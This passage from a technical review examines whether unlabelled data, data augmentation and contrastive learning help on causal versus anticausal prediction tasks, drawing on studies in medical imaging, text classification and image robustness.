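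Jin and colleagues also surveyed published results on semi-supervised learning for language. The average improvement was 0.04 points across 55 results on causal tasks and 1.70 points across 50 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). The averages fit the theory better than the spread of the causal results does. The causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, about twice that of the anticausal results, so unlabelled data must have helped considerably in some causal tasks and done harm in others. If the inputs carried no information about the mechanism, most of the causal results should be close to zero. A method's reliance on a false cluster assumption can explain the harm, but the large gains need another explanation.

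Jin and colleagues warn that confounding may blur the distinction between the two kinds of task. They add that the survey may suffer from selection bias, and that researchers put more effort into some tasks than others, which could exaggerate the difference.

The same principle predicts the opposite pattern when the distribution of inputs changes. A rule for predicting the effect from the cause should transfer better than a rule for predicting the cause from the effect, as with altitude and temperature. Jin and colleagues reviewed published attempts to adapt a model to a new kind of text with a few labelled examples. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones (p = 0.023). If this holds generally, unlabelled data help most in the tasks where a trained model is most likely to need correcting when the input distribution changes.

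### Pre-training also helps with causal tasks

The main objection to the theory is that pre-training on unlabelled data seems to help with tasks that the theory's supporters class as causal. Some of the clearest cases are in medical imaging, because researchers there have worked out the causal direction of common tasks.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest testing whether an image causes its annotation by asking if editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. Editing a photograph of the skin could change a dermatologist's judgement of it but not a biopsy result, so predicting the judgement from the photograph is causal and predicting the biopsy result is anticausal. *Segmentation*, which means marking the pixels that belong to a tumour or organ, is also causal, because radiologists draw the outlines on the image. Castro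 and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is "theoretically futile" for causal tasks and that there is "very little hope" of segmentation fundamentally benefiting from unlabelled images.

Researchers have since made heavy use of unlabelled scans for this purpose. *FDIF* (2026) describes self-supervised learning as the dominant way to pre-train models for three-dimensional medical images. *Beyond Instance-Level Self-Supervision in 3D Multi-Modal Medical Imaging* (2026) compares pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch on four sets of brain scans, and finds a clear advantage for pre-training in most tasks. It measures accuracy by the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the predicted and hand-drawn regions coincide and 0% when they don't overlap. Self-supervised networks scored higher than the best network trained from scratch on all three of the conditions given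 here, where the latter reached 65.5% for tumours that had spread to the brain, 84.02% for glioblastoma and 77.33% for strokes.

Parsing and summarization raise the same problem, since language models pre-trained on raw text are now a standard starting point for both. The survey by Jin and colleagues does little to resolve it, because many of its results come from papers cited in a 2013 review and so predate this kind of pre-training.

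Pre-training differs from the setting in the theory, where the extra inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *GALA-3D* (2026), for example, presents a segmentation model pre-trained on a collection with no head images and no overlap with the evaluation datasets. Any benefit for head scans would have to come from something more general than a better estimate of their distribution.

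It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the data being unlabelled. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) argues that pre-training on labelled scans should transfer to segmentation better than self-supervised pre-training, because learning to outline organs and tumours teaches a network directly about edges and anatomical structures. So if a self-supervised network beats one trained from scratch, this shows that pre-training helps, but not that unlabelled data are particularly good for it.

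### Possible replies

**The input and the annotation may share a cause.** Unlabelled inputs may then be informative, as in the confounded datasets of the 2012 comparison. In medical imaging, Castro and colleagues note that radiologists may already know the patient's diagnosis when they draw an outline on a scan. The disease then affects both the scan and the outline, although Castro and colleagues still class the task as causal.

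The following extension of this reply is an inference, not a published result. A good annotator tries to recover something that caused the input. For example, a careful outline follows the real edge of a tumour that was there before the scan, and a linguist diagrams a grammatical structure that the sentence already had. Predicting the animal from a cow photograph is anticausal, but predicting the label someone gave the photograph is causal by the editing test. If annotators are nearly always right, the two tasks have almost the same P(Y | X), so unlabelled photographs can't be informative for one and useless for the other. The editing test is therefore a poor guide to the value of unlabelled data when annotations are accurate. It should work better when they depend on arbitrary rules, such as how much of the swelling around a tumour to include. Castro and colleagues would probably disagree,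 since they stress that a segmentation model learns to copy a particular annotation process and not the true anatomy.

**Unlabelled data may make the mechanism easier to estimate.** Castro and colleagues accept that unlabelled data can make an imperfect model less sensitive to which labelled examples it received and reduce the number of labels it needs. von Kügelgen and colleagues add that researchers usually measure success by average loss, which depends on P(X) as well as on P(Y | X). Suppose Y = X² and the learner can fit only a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1, and if they are spread between 2 and 3, it has a slope of 5. Unlabelled inputs help the learner choose the best line even though they contain no information about the curve.

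This explanation for the success of pre-training is an inference, and probably incomplete. Pre-trained networks are thought to do well because they have learned useful features, such as edges and textures. But if the features that are common in scans are also the ones radiologists use to draw outlines, P(X) carries information about P(Y | X). Pre-training on artificial data would help to distinguish these possibilities. *FDIF* proposes such a method, which generates training examples from mathematical formulas. If this worked as well as pre-training on real scans, the benefit would be very unlikely to come from the distribution of real scans. Varying the number of labels would also help. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (2025) pre-trains on 98,815 unlabelled scans, then fine-tunes with either 25% or 100% of the available labels. If the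 benefit disappeared with more labels, that would suggest that pre-training only reduces the number of labels needed, although it wouldn't show how.

**The independent mechanisms principle may be false for these tasks.** Suppose the university waits until it has all the scores and then gives grants to the top 10%. The score still causes the decision, but the mechanism now depends on the distribution of scores, so anyone with a large set of unlabelled scores can work out the cutoff.

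Geiger and Kern give an example of a learner that expects such a link. The effect is the cause plus noise, and the learner initially believes that the average cause and the average noise are both around 0 and that the two have a correlation of 0.75. If it then learns from unlabelled causes that their average is 1, its best guess for the average noise rises from 0 to 0.75, although it has observed no effects. The change comes entirely from the learner's initial belief in the correlation, so the unlabelled data mislead the learner if that belief is wrong.

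Design and evolution can break the principle, and Jin and colleagues point out that a teacher can too, by adapting questions to the students who will answer them. The principle plausibly also fails for parsing and segmentation, though this is again an inference. Linguists designed their grammatical categories to describe patterns in real sentences, and radiologists learned to recognize the edge of a tumour by looking at many scans. In both cases people shaped the rule for annotating inputs to fit the inputs they had seen, as a university does when it chooses its cutoff after looking at the scores.

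A defender of the theory can use these replies to explain away almost any counterexample, by suggesting a hidden common cause or a dependence between the mechanisms whenever unlabelled data help with a causal task. A fair test would have to establish both the causal direction and the independence of the mechanisms before measuring the benefit. This is possible for the cipher or a cutoff chosen in advance, but much harder for annotations people make by looking at images or reading text.

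## Data augmentation as a simulated intervention

Unlabelled data help only where the distribution of inputs carries information about the labels. Data augmentation relies instead on the knowledge of the person who chooses the alterations. Someone who recolours animal photographs and keeps their labels assumes that colour does not determine which animal is shown. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) works out when such an alteration amounts to an intervention. In practice, deciding which features to alter is harder.

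### A hidden cause of both landscape and animal

In the photographer's model, the animal affects the landscape. Ilse and colleagues use a different graph, in which a hidden confounder c affects both the environment d (which they call the "domain") and the label y. The environment affects some features of the image, h_d, such as the colours and textures of the ground. The label affects other features, h_y, such as the animal's shape. The image x depends on both sets of features, so x := f(h_d, h_y).

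Their example of a confounder is the country. Suppose half of the photographs come from Switzerland, where 90% of the animals are cows and 90% of the landscapes are green. The other half come from a desert country, where both figures are 10%. Within either country, the landscape gives no information about the animal. In the pooled collection, however, 82% of the animals on green ground are cows, because a photograph with a green landscape is probably Swiss.

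Choosing each animal's landscape by a coin toss would remove the arrow into the landscape and therefore this link to the label, but nobody can do this for photographs that already exist. Intervening on h_d would be enough, because the environment affects the image only through h_d. Ilse and colleagues argue that altering the finished image can sometimes simulate such an intervention.

### When an alteration matches an intervention

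Their condition is

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

Augmentation alters an image after it is taken, whereas an intervention changes the features h_d before the image is taken. For augmentation to simulate an intervention, every alteration must have a matching intervention that produces the same image and leaves the label's features h_y unchanged.

Rotated digits satisfy this almost exactly. Let h_d be the angle θ at which a digit stands and h_y its shape s. Turning the finished image by φ gives the same image as writing the digit at the angle θ + φ:

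rotate_φ(f(θ, s)) = f(θ + φ, s)

Meeting the condition is not enough to break the spurious link, since the size of the alteration matters too. If φ is equally likely to be any angle in the full circle, so is θ + φ, whatever θ was, and the new angle is unrelated to the environment. If φ stays within 15° either way, digits from a 30° environment end up between 15° and 45°, and digits from a 60° environment between 45° and 75°. The angle still identifies the environment. (Full rotation has a cost of its own, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.)

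Hue works in the same way because it is an angle on the colour wheel. Rotating the hue of a red digit by 120° gives the digit that green ink would have produced, and the black background stays black. In a photograph, the same operation turns the grass blue and a brown cow green. Changing the landscape could not produce that picture, so the condition fails unless all colour, including the animal's, belongs to h_d.

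Giving every image the same colour would also break the link, but this requires estimating each image's original colour. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work on microscope images of tissue, in which random recolouring worked better than standardizing the colours.

### Three readings of one altered image

Suppose someone cuts a cow out of a photograph of a grassy field and pastes it onto sand. We can understand the result in at least three ways, each requiring different assumptions.

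An augmented dataset may be a sample from a population under an intervention. The altered pictures as a group should then resemble those photographers would have collected if the ground had been random. Individual pictures can have wrong details, as long as the errors don't depend on the label.

An altered image may also be a counterfactual, showing a particular cow as it would have looked on sand. This is more demanding, because if long grass hid the hooves in the original, the new picture should show them, and simply pasting the cow onto sand leaves them out. Ilse and colleagues accept that each altered image can count as a counterfactual. They argue that making many random versions of each image averages over the counterfactuals, which leaves only a claim about the population.

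An augmentation may instead express a symmetry, meaning that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. We don't need to explain how the altered picture could have arisen, so green cows on blue grass are acceptable. But a symmetry does not guarantee that augmentation will help. An upside-down giraffe is still a giraffe, yet Ilse and colleagues found that random rotations sharply reduced accuracy on one image benchmark. They think this is because animals and people are usually upright, which is a useful clue to the label.

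### Choosing augmentations that hide the environment

If an augmentation breaks the link between the environment and h_d, it should become harder to tell which environment an image came from. Ilse and colleagues turn this into a selection method:

1. Split the images from the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation on a list of ten, train a classifier on altered images to predict the environment, and measure its accuracy on the validation set.
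3. Choose the augmentation with the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

They then train an ordinary classifier for the real task with the chosen augmentations. The three benchmarks were handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each environment, the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, and PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The figures are accuracy in environments that were not part of the training data:

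| Benchmark | Chosen augmentations | None | Chosen | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | rotation | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | hue, translation | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The result for coloured digits is close to the limit, since shape matches the label only 75% of the time. On PACS, the best of the eight competing methods averaged 73.4%. Most of the gain on PACS came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

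The selection step deserves less credit than these results suggest. It clearly worked for rotated digits, where rotation reduced the environment classifier's accuracy to 65% and every other augmentation left it at 89% or more. On PACS, all ten augmentations left it between 96.0% and 97.0%, and the method rejected rotation, the augmentation that did so much damage, by a margin of only about 0.1 percentage points. A classifier trained on recoloured images could still recognize a picture's style 96% of the time, so the chosen augmentations can't have done much to hide the environment as a whole. They probably helped by removing colour, a clue that is useless for black-and-white sketches.

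For coloured digits, the method had almost no signal to measure because the two training environments differ only in how often colour matches the label. A short calculation shows that even the best possible environment classifier would be right only about 52.5% of the time, and the measured accuracies were all between 50.0% and 50.4%. The method chose hue augmentation, which removes the spurious colour, but also translation, which doesn't affect it.

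A deeper weakness is that the method measures only how an augmentation affects information about the environment. Painting every image black would reduce the environment classifier to chance accuracy, but it would also remove the information about the label. Ilse and colleagues limit the strength of each augmentation to avoid such extremes, but they acknowledge that they usually can't check whether an augmentation has altered h_y or missed part of h_d.

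Augmentation may still help when it damages some label features. In a simulation with five label features and five environment features, noise was added to some of the features and a linear model was fitted. As long as the noise disturbed at least three environment features, the error in a new environment was lower than without augmentation, even when label features were disturbed too.

### Penalizing differences between pictures of the same thing

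Sometimes nobody knows which features will change, but the data include several pictures of the same person or object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use these groups in place of labelled environments. If two photographs show the same person with the same label, any difference between the network's outputs for them must come from something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Their method therefore minimizes

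average loss + λ × average variance of the outputs within a group

where a group contains examples that share both an identity and a label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An ordinary penalty on large weights also reduces the differences between groups, which the classifier needs.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen connect this to the worst-case risk. They prove that for small changes in the irrelevant features, the highest expected loss is approximately

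average loss + √ξ × average standard deviation of the loss within a group

where ξ is the largest permitted change, measured against the normal variation within a group. The weight of the penalty therefore corresponds to the size of the interventions that the classifier should withstand. For a simple linear case, they also show that ordinary training has unlimited loss under arbitrarily large changes, while an infinitely strong penalty approaches the best achievable worst-case loss as the data grow. This requires at least as many grouped examples as there are irrelevant dimensions.

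One of their experiments used 20,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to detect glasses. They compressed the photographs of people wearing glasses more heavily, which reduced the quality by a barely visible amount. An ordinary network had an error rate of 2% on new photographs with the same pattern and 65% when the pattern was reversed. Adding a penalty based on 5,000 grouped photographs lowered the error rate under the reversed pattern to 28% but raised it under the original pattern to 13%.

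They then replaced the groups with pairs, each made up of a photograph with glasses and a copy compressed by a different amount. Adding the copies to ordinary training made no noticeable difference, since photographs with glasses were still the heavily compressed ones. As an intervention on a population, this augmentation fails because picture quality still depends on the label. The penalty nevertheless performed better with these pairs than with different photographs of the same person. Comparing two versions of one example shows the learner what to ignore, even if the versions are badly distributed. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of pairing with their recoloured digits.

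In another experiment, the task was to tell men from women when nearly all the men in the training data wore glasses and the women did not. With only 500 grouped examples among 16,982, the penalty reduced the error on women with glasses and men without them from 38.5% to 24.1%. Penalizing the variance among all pictures with the same label gave no such improvement, so the benefit came from knowing which pictures showed the same person.

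The penalty assumes that some features keep the same distribution given the label in every environment. Goddard and Xiang (2026) note in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that this assumption belongs to anticausal prediction, and that the general case, where inputs include both causes and effects of the label, remains open.

### Which features to randomize

A camera trap stays in one place, so its background identifies the environment. Part of that background is worth keeping, because a savanna makes an elephant more likely than a Guatemalan forest does, and this will also be true of cameras that nobody has installed yet. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, therefore sort features by two criteria:

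| Feature | Varies between cameras | Predicts the species at new cameras | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | no | yes | the animal's shape |
| Noise | no | no | the direction it faces |
| Robust background | yes | yes | savanna or forest |
| Spurious background | yes | no | two trees or three |

Generic augmentations, such as flips, randomize only the noise. Augmentations that aim to hide the environment randomize both the spurious and the non-spurious background. A *targeted* augmentation randomizes only the spurious background.

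Gao and colleagues compare the three in a linear model with unlimited examples from each of D training environments. Let p be the number of background features, and let K be the error that a model adds by ignoring the background completely. The expected error above that of the best possible model is then

- at least K(1 − D/p) with no augmentation or a generic one, if D is less than p
- exactly K if the augmentation randomizes the whole background
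- at most a quantity that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D with a targeted augmentation, once D is large enough

With fewer cameras than background features, a model can recognize each camera by its trees and memorize which habitat it stands in. This works perfectly on the training cameras but is useless elsewhere. More photographs from the same cameras don't help, and neither do flips, which in effect supply more of the same photographs. With 200 environments, 5 robust background features, 500 spurious ones, and the variance ratio Gao and colleagues use in their simulations, the lower bound without augmentation is 60% of K, while the upper bound with a targeted augmentation is about 7% of K.

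They tested this on three real collections. For 243 camera traps, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded its species, which roughly preserves the habitat. For tissue slides from three hospitals, they varied the colour of the stain, and for recordings from nine microphones, they pasted each bird call into another recording from the same region. Two of the scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each species and counts rare species as much as common ones:

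| Data and measure | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Bird calls, macro F1 | 31.8% | 37.8% |

Scores fell when the augmentation did not preserve the habitat. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the score at new cameras from 36.5% to 34.7%, and mixing bird calls across regions lowered the score from 37.8% to 33.7%. Training without augmentation scored lower still, at 30.2% for the animal images and 27.8% for the bird calls. So most of the gain came from randomizing the details, and a smaller part came from preserving the habitat.

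These results suggest a problem with the selection method of Ilse and colleagues, which picks the augmentation that gives the lowest accuracy at predicting the environment. A random background from any camera hides the environment better than one from a suitable habitat, so the method would presumably pick the worse augmentation. This is partly because the aims differ. Gao and colleagues want good average performance on new environments drawn from the same population as the training ones. If zoos began to install camera traps, the link between habitat and species would break, and the augmentation that ignored habitat might do better.

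The benefit was smaller for a network with broad pre-training. Gao and colleagues used the same data to fine-tune CLIP, a large model pre-trained on captioned images. Targeted augmentation raised its score on images from new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5%, and its accuracy on slides from a new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks with augmentation.

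### Edited text whose label changes

Film reviews have no simple equivalent of recolouring. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to turn negative reviews into positive ones, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. This changes the label and keeps the irrelevant features, whereas recolouring changes an irrelevant feature and keeps the label. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

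In the original reviews, the word "horror" is correlated with negative opinions. A negative review of a horror film and its positive revision both contain the word, so it does not predict sentiment in the edited pairs. The revisions remove the spurious correlation without anyone having to identify it in advance.

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on 1,707 original reviews and tested them on original and revised ones. A simple linear classifier was 80.0% accurate on the originals and 51.0% on the revisions. Training it on both original and revised reviews raised its accuracy to 83.7% and 87.3%. The language model BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of other text, reached 87.4% and 82.2% when trained on the original reviews alone, so it depended much less on the spurious words.

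A better test uses reviews from elsewhere and compares equal amounts of training data. BERT was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews when trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them revisions, and 80.0% accurate when trained on 3,400 original reviews. Including revisions also raised its accuracy by about four percentage points on both Twitter messages and Yelp reviews. However, BERT could distinguish revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. A model could therefore in principle treat the two kinds differently, as the network that Wang and colleagues tested apparently did with coloured digits.

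The method worked less well on natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples were no more useful than the same number of new ones and could make models less robust to difficult test cases.

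Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of a scene. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, the number appears equally often in true and false sentences. A model then learns to ignore "two" just as it learned to ignore "horror", even though the number, unlike the genre, affects the correct label.

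They prove this for a linear model whose relevant and spurious features are equally strong. Editing all the relevant features gives exactly the classifier that ignores the spurious ones. If the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal, measured by the squared difference between the classes, the classifier is worse than one trained without edits.

Their experiments partly support the explanation. On natural language inference, they compared training on 1,400 ordinary examples with training on 1,400 examples in which editors had only inserted words. Training on the insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but reduced it from 75.2% to 67.8% on replaced words and from 69.3% to 55.0% on changes to a negation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit they tested. Including more kinds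 of edit in a training set of fixed size also improved results on text from other sources, as the explanation predicts.

Joshi and He found that the edits could also strengthen spurious correlations. Natural language inference data has two known ones, between shared words and entailment and between "not" and contradiction. Both became stronger in the edited data, probably because editors repeatedly took the same shortcuts.

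One response was to automate the edits and make them more varied. *CORE* (2022) finds relevant passages and uses them to guide its edits, which are noisier than human edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to make looser edits that change more of a review. These improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings did better than human edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the idea to pairs of images and captions. Removing the pairs that human checkers had marked as wrong made little difference to the results. However, looser edits weaken the original argument, because the more an edit changes besides the label, the less reason there is to think that the irrelevant features stayed fixed.

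### Reducing bias from a hidden common cause

In the graph of Ilse and colleagues, the label affects the image. Akbar and colleagues consider the opposite direction, where an input X affects an outcome Y and a hidden variable C affects both:

Y := f(X) + effect of C + noise

The aim is to find f, which gives the average outcome if someone sets X. In one test, a laptop screen shows a nine-pixel image that changes the voltage of a light sensor. A hidden variable controls two lamps, one shining on the sensor and the other on the webcam that records the image. A regression of voltage on the recorded image mixes the effects of the screen and the lamps, and collecting more data does not separate them.

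Akbar and colleagues assume a symmetry in which f(gx) = f(x) for a set of alterations g. These alterations would not have changed the outcome, so pairing the altered inputs with the original outcomes gives the same joint distribution as a soft intervention that randomly altered X before Y occurred. The researchers don't need counterfactuals or a full causal graph for this step.

They prove that such alterations help a linear model only if they disturb spurious features, and that, if the variables are normally distributed, the alterations never increase the error caused by confounding. The estimate of an individual effect can still get worse. For example, let X₁ and X₂ each be C plus independent noise, where C and the noise terms all have variance 1, and let Y = X₁ + C. The true effects of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0. Ordinary regression gives weights of 1.33 and 0.33, because both inputs help to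 predict C. Adding noise to X₂ is a valid augmentation, since X₂ has no effect on Y. As the noise grows, the weights approach 1.5 and 0. The squared error in predicting the effect of an intervention on both inputs falls from 0.67 to 0.5, as the theorem requires, but the estimated effect of X₁ gets worse, because the regression relies more on X₁ to predict C as X₂ becomes less informative.

Their second method borrows from *instrumental variables*, which are sources of variation in X that are unrelated to C and affect Y only through X. The random number that determines an alteration is such a source, except that it has no effect on Y. The standard method therefore requires only that predictions not vary with the alteration on average, which many predictors satisfy. Akbar and colleagues choose among them by adding α times the ordinary loss. They prove that in the linear model, the result minimizes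 the highest loss over alterations with up to 1 + 1/α times the original variance, or 11 times if α is 0.1. Its error from confounding is never higher than that of plain augmentation.

In both the simulations and the sensor experiment, plain augmentation did better than ordinary regression, and the worst-case version did better still. The simulations used the true f to construct the alterations, which nobody could do in practice. The sensor experiment used added noise on the inputs, which presumably changes the real voltage a little, so the symmetry was only approximate.

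They conclude that people who don't know which features are spurious can apply every outcome-preserving augmentation they have, since this should do no worse than ordinary training. Benchmarks by Ilse and colleagues are evidence against this advice for images, because applying all ten augmentations gave lower accuracy than applying none on both rotated digits and PACS. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a linear model, unlimited data and an exact symmetry. But an augmentation that preserves the label of every image can still remove a clue, such as a giraffe's upright posture, that a classifier needs when the rest of the picture is unclear.

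## Contrastive learning as invariant prediction

Someone who recolours a labelled photograph only has to make sure that the label still fits. In contrastive learning the alterations come before anyone has chosen a task, so there is no label to check them against. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, nevertheless describe it as learning predictions that stay the same under interventions. Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty to an ordinary contrastive loss. Their theory offers a reason why learning to recognize individual photographs should help with later tasks. (A rival explanation, based on the mutual information between two views, needs no causal graph.)

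### The graph and the invariance it implies

In their graph, content C and style S are independent, and each has an arrow to the image X. Content also has an arrow to every later task Yₜ, such as naming the animal, but style has none. The joint distribution is therefore

P(C) × P(S) × P(X | C, S) × P(Yₜ | C)

The intervention do(S := s) removes the factor P(S) and fixes the style at s in P(X | C, S). Summing over all possible images leaves P(C) × P(Yₜ | C), and dividing by P(C) gives

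P(Yₜ | C, do(S := s)) = P(Yₜ | C)

for every style s. Once the content is known, changing the style makes no difference to the prediction.

This derivation does not assume that content and style are independent, so it also holds in the photographer's model, where the animal influences the landscape, as long as style does not affect the task. Assuming independence leads to the stronger claim that style carries no information about the task even without interventions, which is false if most cows stand on grass.

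A network never receives C, however. It computes a representation f(X), and P(Yₜ | f(X)) can easily change with the style, for instance if f has picked up the grass. Mitrovic and colleagues therefore turn the invariance into a requirement on f:

P(Yₜ | f(X), do(S := s)) = P(Yₜ | f(X), do(S := s′)) for all styles s and s′

To train a network on this, the method uses augmentations in place of interventions on style, which are unavailable, and a made-up task in place of the later tasks, which are unknown.

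### One training step

In the made-up task, every photograph is a class of its own, and the network has to work out which photograph a view came from. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of photographs and treat each as a separate class.
2. Make two views of every photograph, using randomly chosen augmentations t and t′.
3. Encode the views and turn their similarities into probabilities. The probability that the view of photograph i under t belongs with photograph j is exp(sim(xᵢᵗ, xⱼᵗ′)/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over the photographs being compared. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest match.
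4. Compute the contrastive loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right photograph.
5. Swap t and t′, compute the probabilities again, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets. This divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.
6. Adjust the network to reduce the contrastive loss plus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

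Suppose a batch contains a cow on grass, a camel on sand and a sheep on grass. For one view of the cow, the network gives probabilities of 90% to the cow photograph, 8% to the camel and 2% to the sheep, perhaps because recolouring has made the grass look sandy. After the swap, the probabilities are 90%, 2% and 8%. The contrastive loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, both times, so it does not penalise the difference. The divergence is 0.06 × ln 4, or about 0.083, and the penalty trains the network to remove it. The penalty would be zero if the network identified every photograph with certainty, so it acts only on the probability given to the wrong photographs.

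### From breeds to cats and dogs

The link to later tasks depends on *refinement*. One task refines another if any two inputs that share a class in the first also share a class in the second. Classifying pets by breed refines classifying them as cats or dogs, because two Siamese are both cats. It does not refine classifying them by coat colour, because Labradors can be black or yellow. Treating every photograph as its own class refines every task that gives each photograph a single label, because no two photographs share a class.

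Mitrovic and colleagues prove that a representation that is invariant for a task under style interventions is also invariant for every task that it refines. The probability of "cat" shows why:

P(cat | f(X), do(S := s)) = sum over breeds of P(cat | breed) × P(breed | f(X), do(S := s))

The first factor is 1 for cat breeds and 0 for dog breeds, whatever the style. The second factor is the same for every style by assumption, so the sum is too. If a picture gets 50% for Siamese, 30% for Persian, 15% for poodle and 5% for beagle in every style, it gets 80% for cat in every style. The converse is false, because the probabilities for Siamese and Persian could swap from one style to another without changing the total for cat.

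Real training achieves this only approximately. If the divergence between two sets of probabilities is at most ρ, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any class, or group of classes, to √(ρ/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points. *DGCPath* (2026), a contrastive method for representing paths, uses the same inequality to show that a related penalty limits how far predictions from two views can differ.

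### What the augmentations have to cover

The theorem requires invariance under all the style changes that matter in later tasks, but training enforces it only for the chosen augmentations, which Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge cover only some styles. For example, cropping, flipping and recolouring a photograph of a cow on grass leave the cow on grass. The grass also helps identify which photograph a view came from, so the training task encourages the network to represent it.

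An augmentation that only occasionally covers a style change may not be enough either. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers two normally distributed features, of which only the first determines the label, and an augmentation that multiplies the second by a random number. It proves that the average difference between the representations of two views can be arbitrarily small while accuracy still varies substantially with the size of the second feature. For example, a representation might record the first feature correctly except when the second is extremely large. Augmentation rarely produces such values, so they hardly affect the average, but they would be common in an environment where the second feature is always large. ReLIC's penalty is also an average over augmentations, so a small penalty does not establish the invariance that the theorem assumes.

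Zhao and colleagues respond by pulling together the two views that are farthest apart, the worst case, and report better transfer to new tasks. However, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) found that worst-case training on digits did worse than expected when the alterations included strong reductions in contrast. The paper suggests that training kept selecting almost unreadable versions and ignored the rest.

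The theorem also guarantees only invariance, not accuracy. A network that gives every image the same representation is perfectly invariant but useless. The contrastive loss rules this out by keeping the representations of different photographs apart, but *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) shows that once a network is invariant, the loss no longer depends on the data. A network that scattered photographs at random, while keeping all views of each photograph together, could achieve the same loss as one that put cows near other cows. The loss therefore can't explain why similar animals end up together, so the explanation must lie elsewhere, such as in the network's architecture or the course of training.

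*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) suggests that this is a practical problem. It trained an additional network to make features from DINO, a self-supervised image model, invariant to rotation. After training with SimCLR's contrastive loss, the distances between images had almost no relation to the original distances (R² = 0.04). Two other losses, designed to preserve those distances, largely kept the classes separate.

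### The 2020 results

Mitrovic and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet without labels. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations with labels. The supervised ImageNet accuracy in the table is the usual baseline, as reported by Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022) in *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets*.

| Test | ReLIC | SimCLR | Supervised |
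|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 70.3% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-C, corruption error | 76.4 | 87.5 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-R, error | 77.4% | 81.7% | 63.9% |

ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ordinary test photographs. Error is measured relative to that of an early network, which scores 100. ReLIC beat SimCLR by one point on ordinary photographs but by 11 on corrupted ones. This is roughly what the causal account predicts, since invariance should matter most when conditions change. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because ReLIC also compares each view with a small sample of other photographs, while SimCLR uses the whole batch.

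ReLIC ties with supervised training on corrupted photographs. The supervised figure of 76.7 also appears in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it probably comes from a published baseline rather than a network that Mitrovic and colleagues trained for the comparison.

ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, embroidery and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ReLIC's error is 13.5 points higher than the supervised one, but the two figures are probably not comparable. The gap therefore may not mean that ReLIC, which was designed to ignore style, fails to do so. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) gives the same 63.9% for a supervised ResNet-50, and an error of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes. The usual error with all 1,000 classes is about 24%, which suggests that the network was choosing among only the 200 classes. *The Impact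 of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also restricts the choice to these classes when scoring ImageNet-R.

Tomasev and colleagues later reported accuracies on ImageNet-R of 24.0% for supervised training, 18.3% for SimCLR and 23.8% for a newer version of ReLIC. SimCLR's accuracy is the same as in 2020, but supervised accuracy has fallen from 36.1% to 24.0%. On these numbers, ReLIC and supervised training are about equally good. Both get more than three quarters of the pictures wrong, so recolouring and cropping evidently don't prepare a network for styles such as embroidery.

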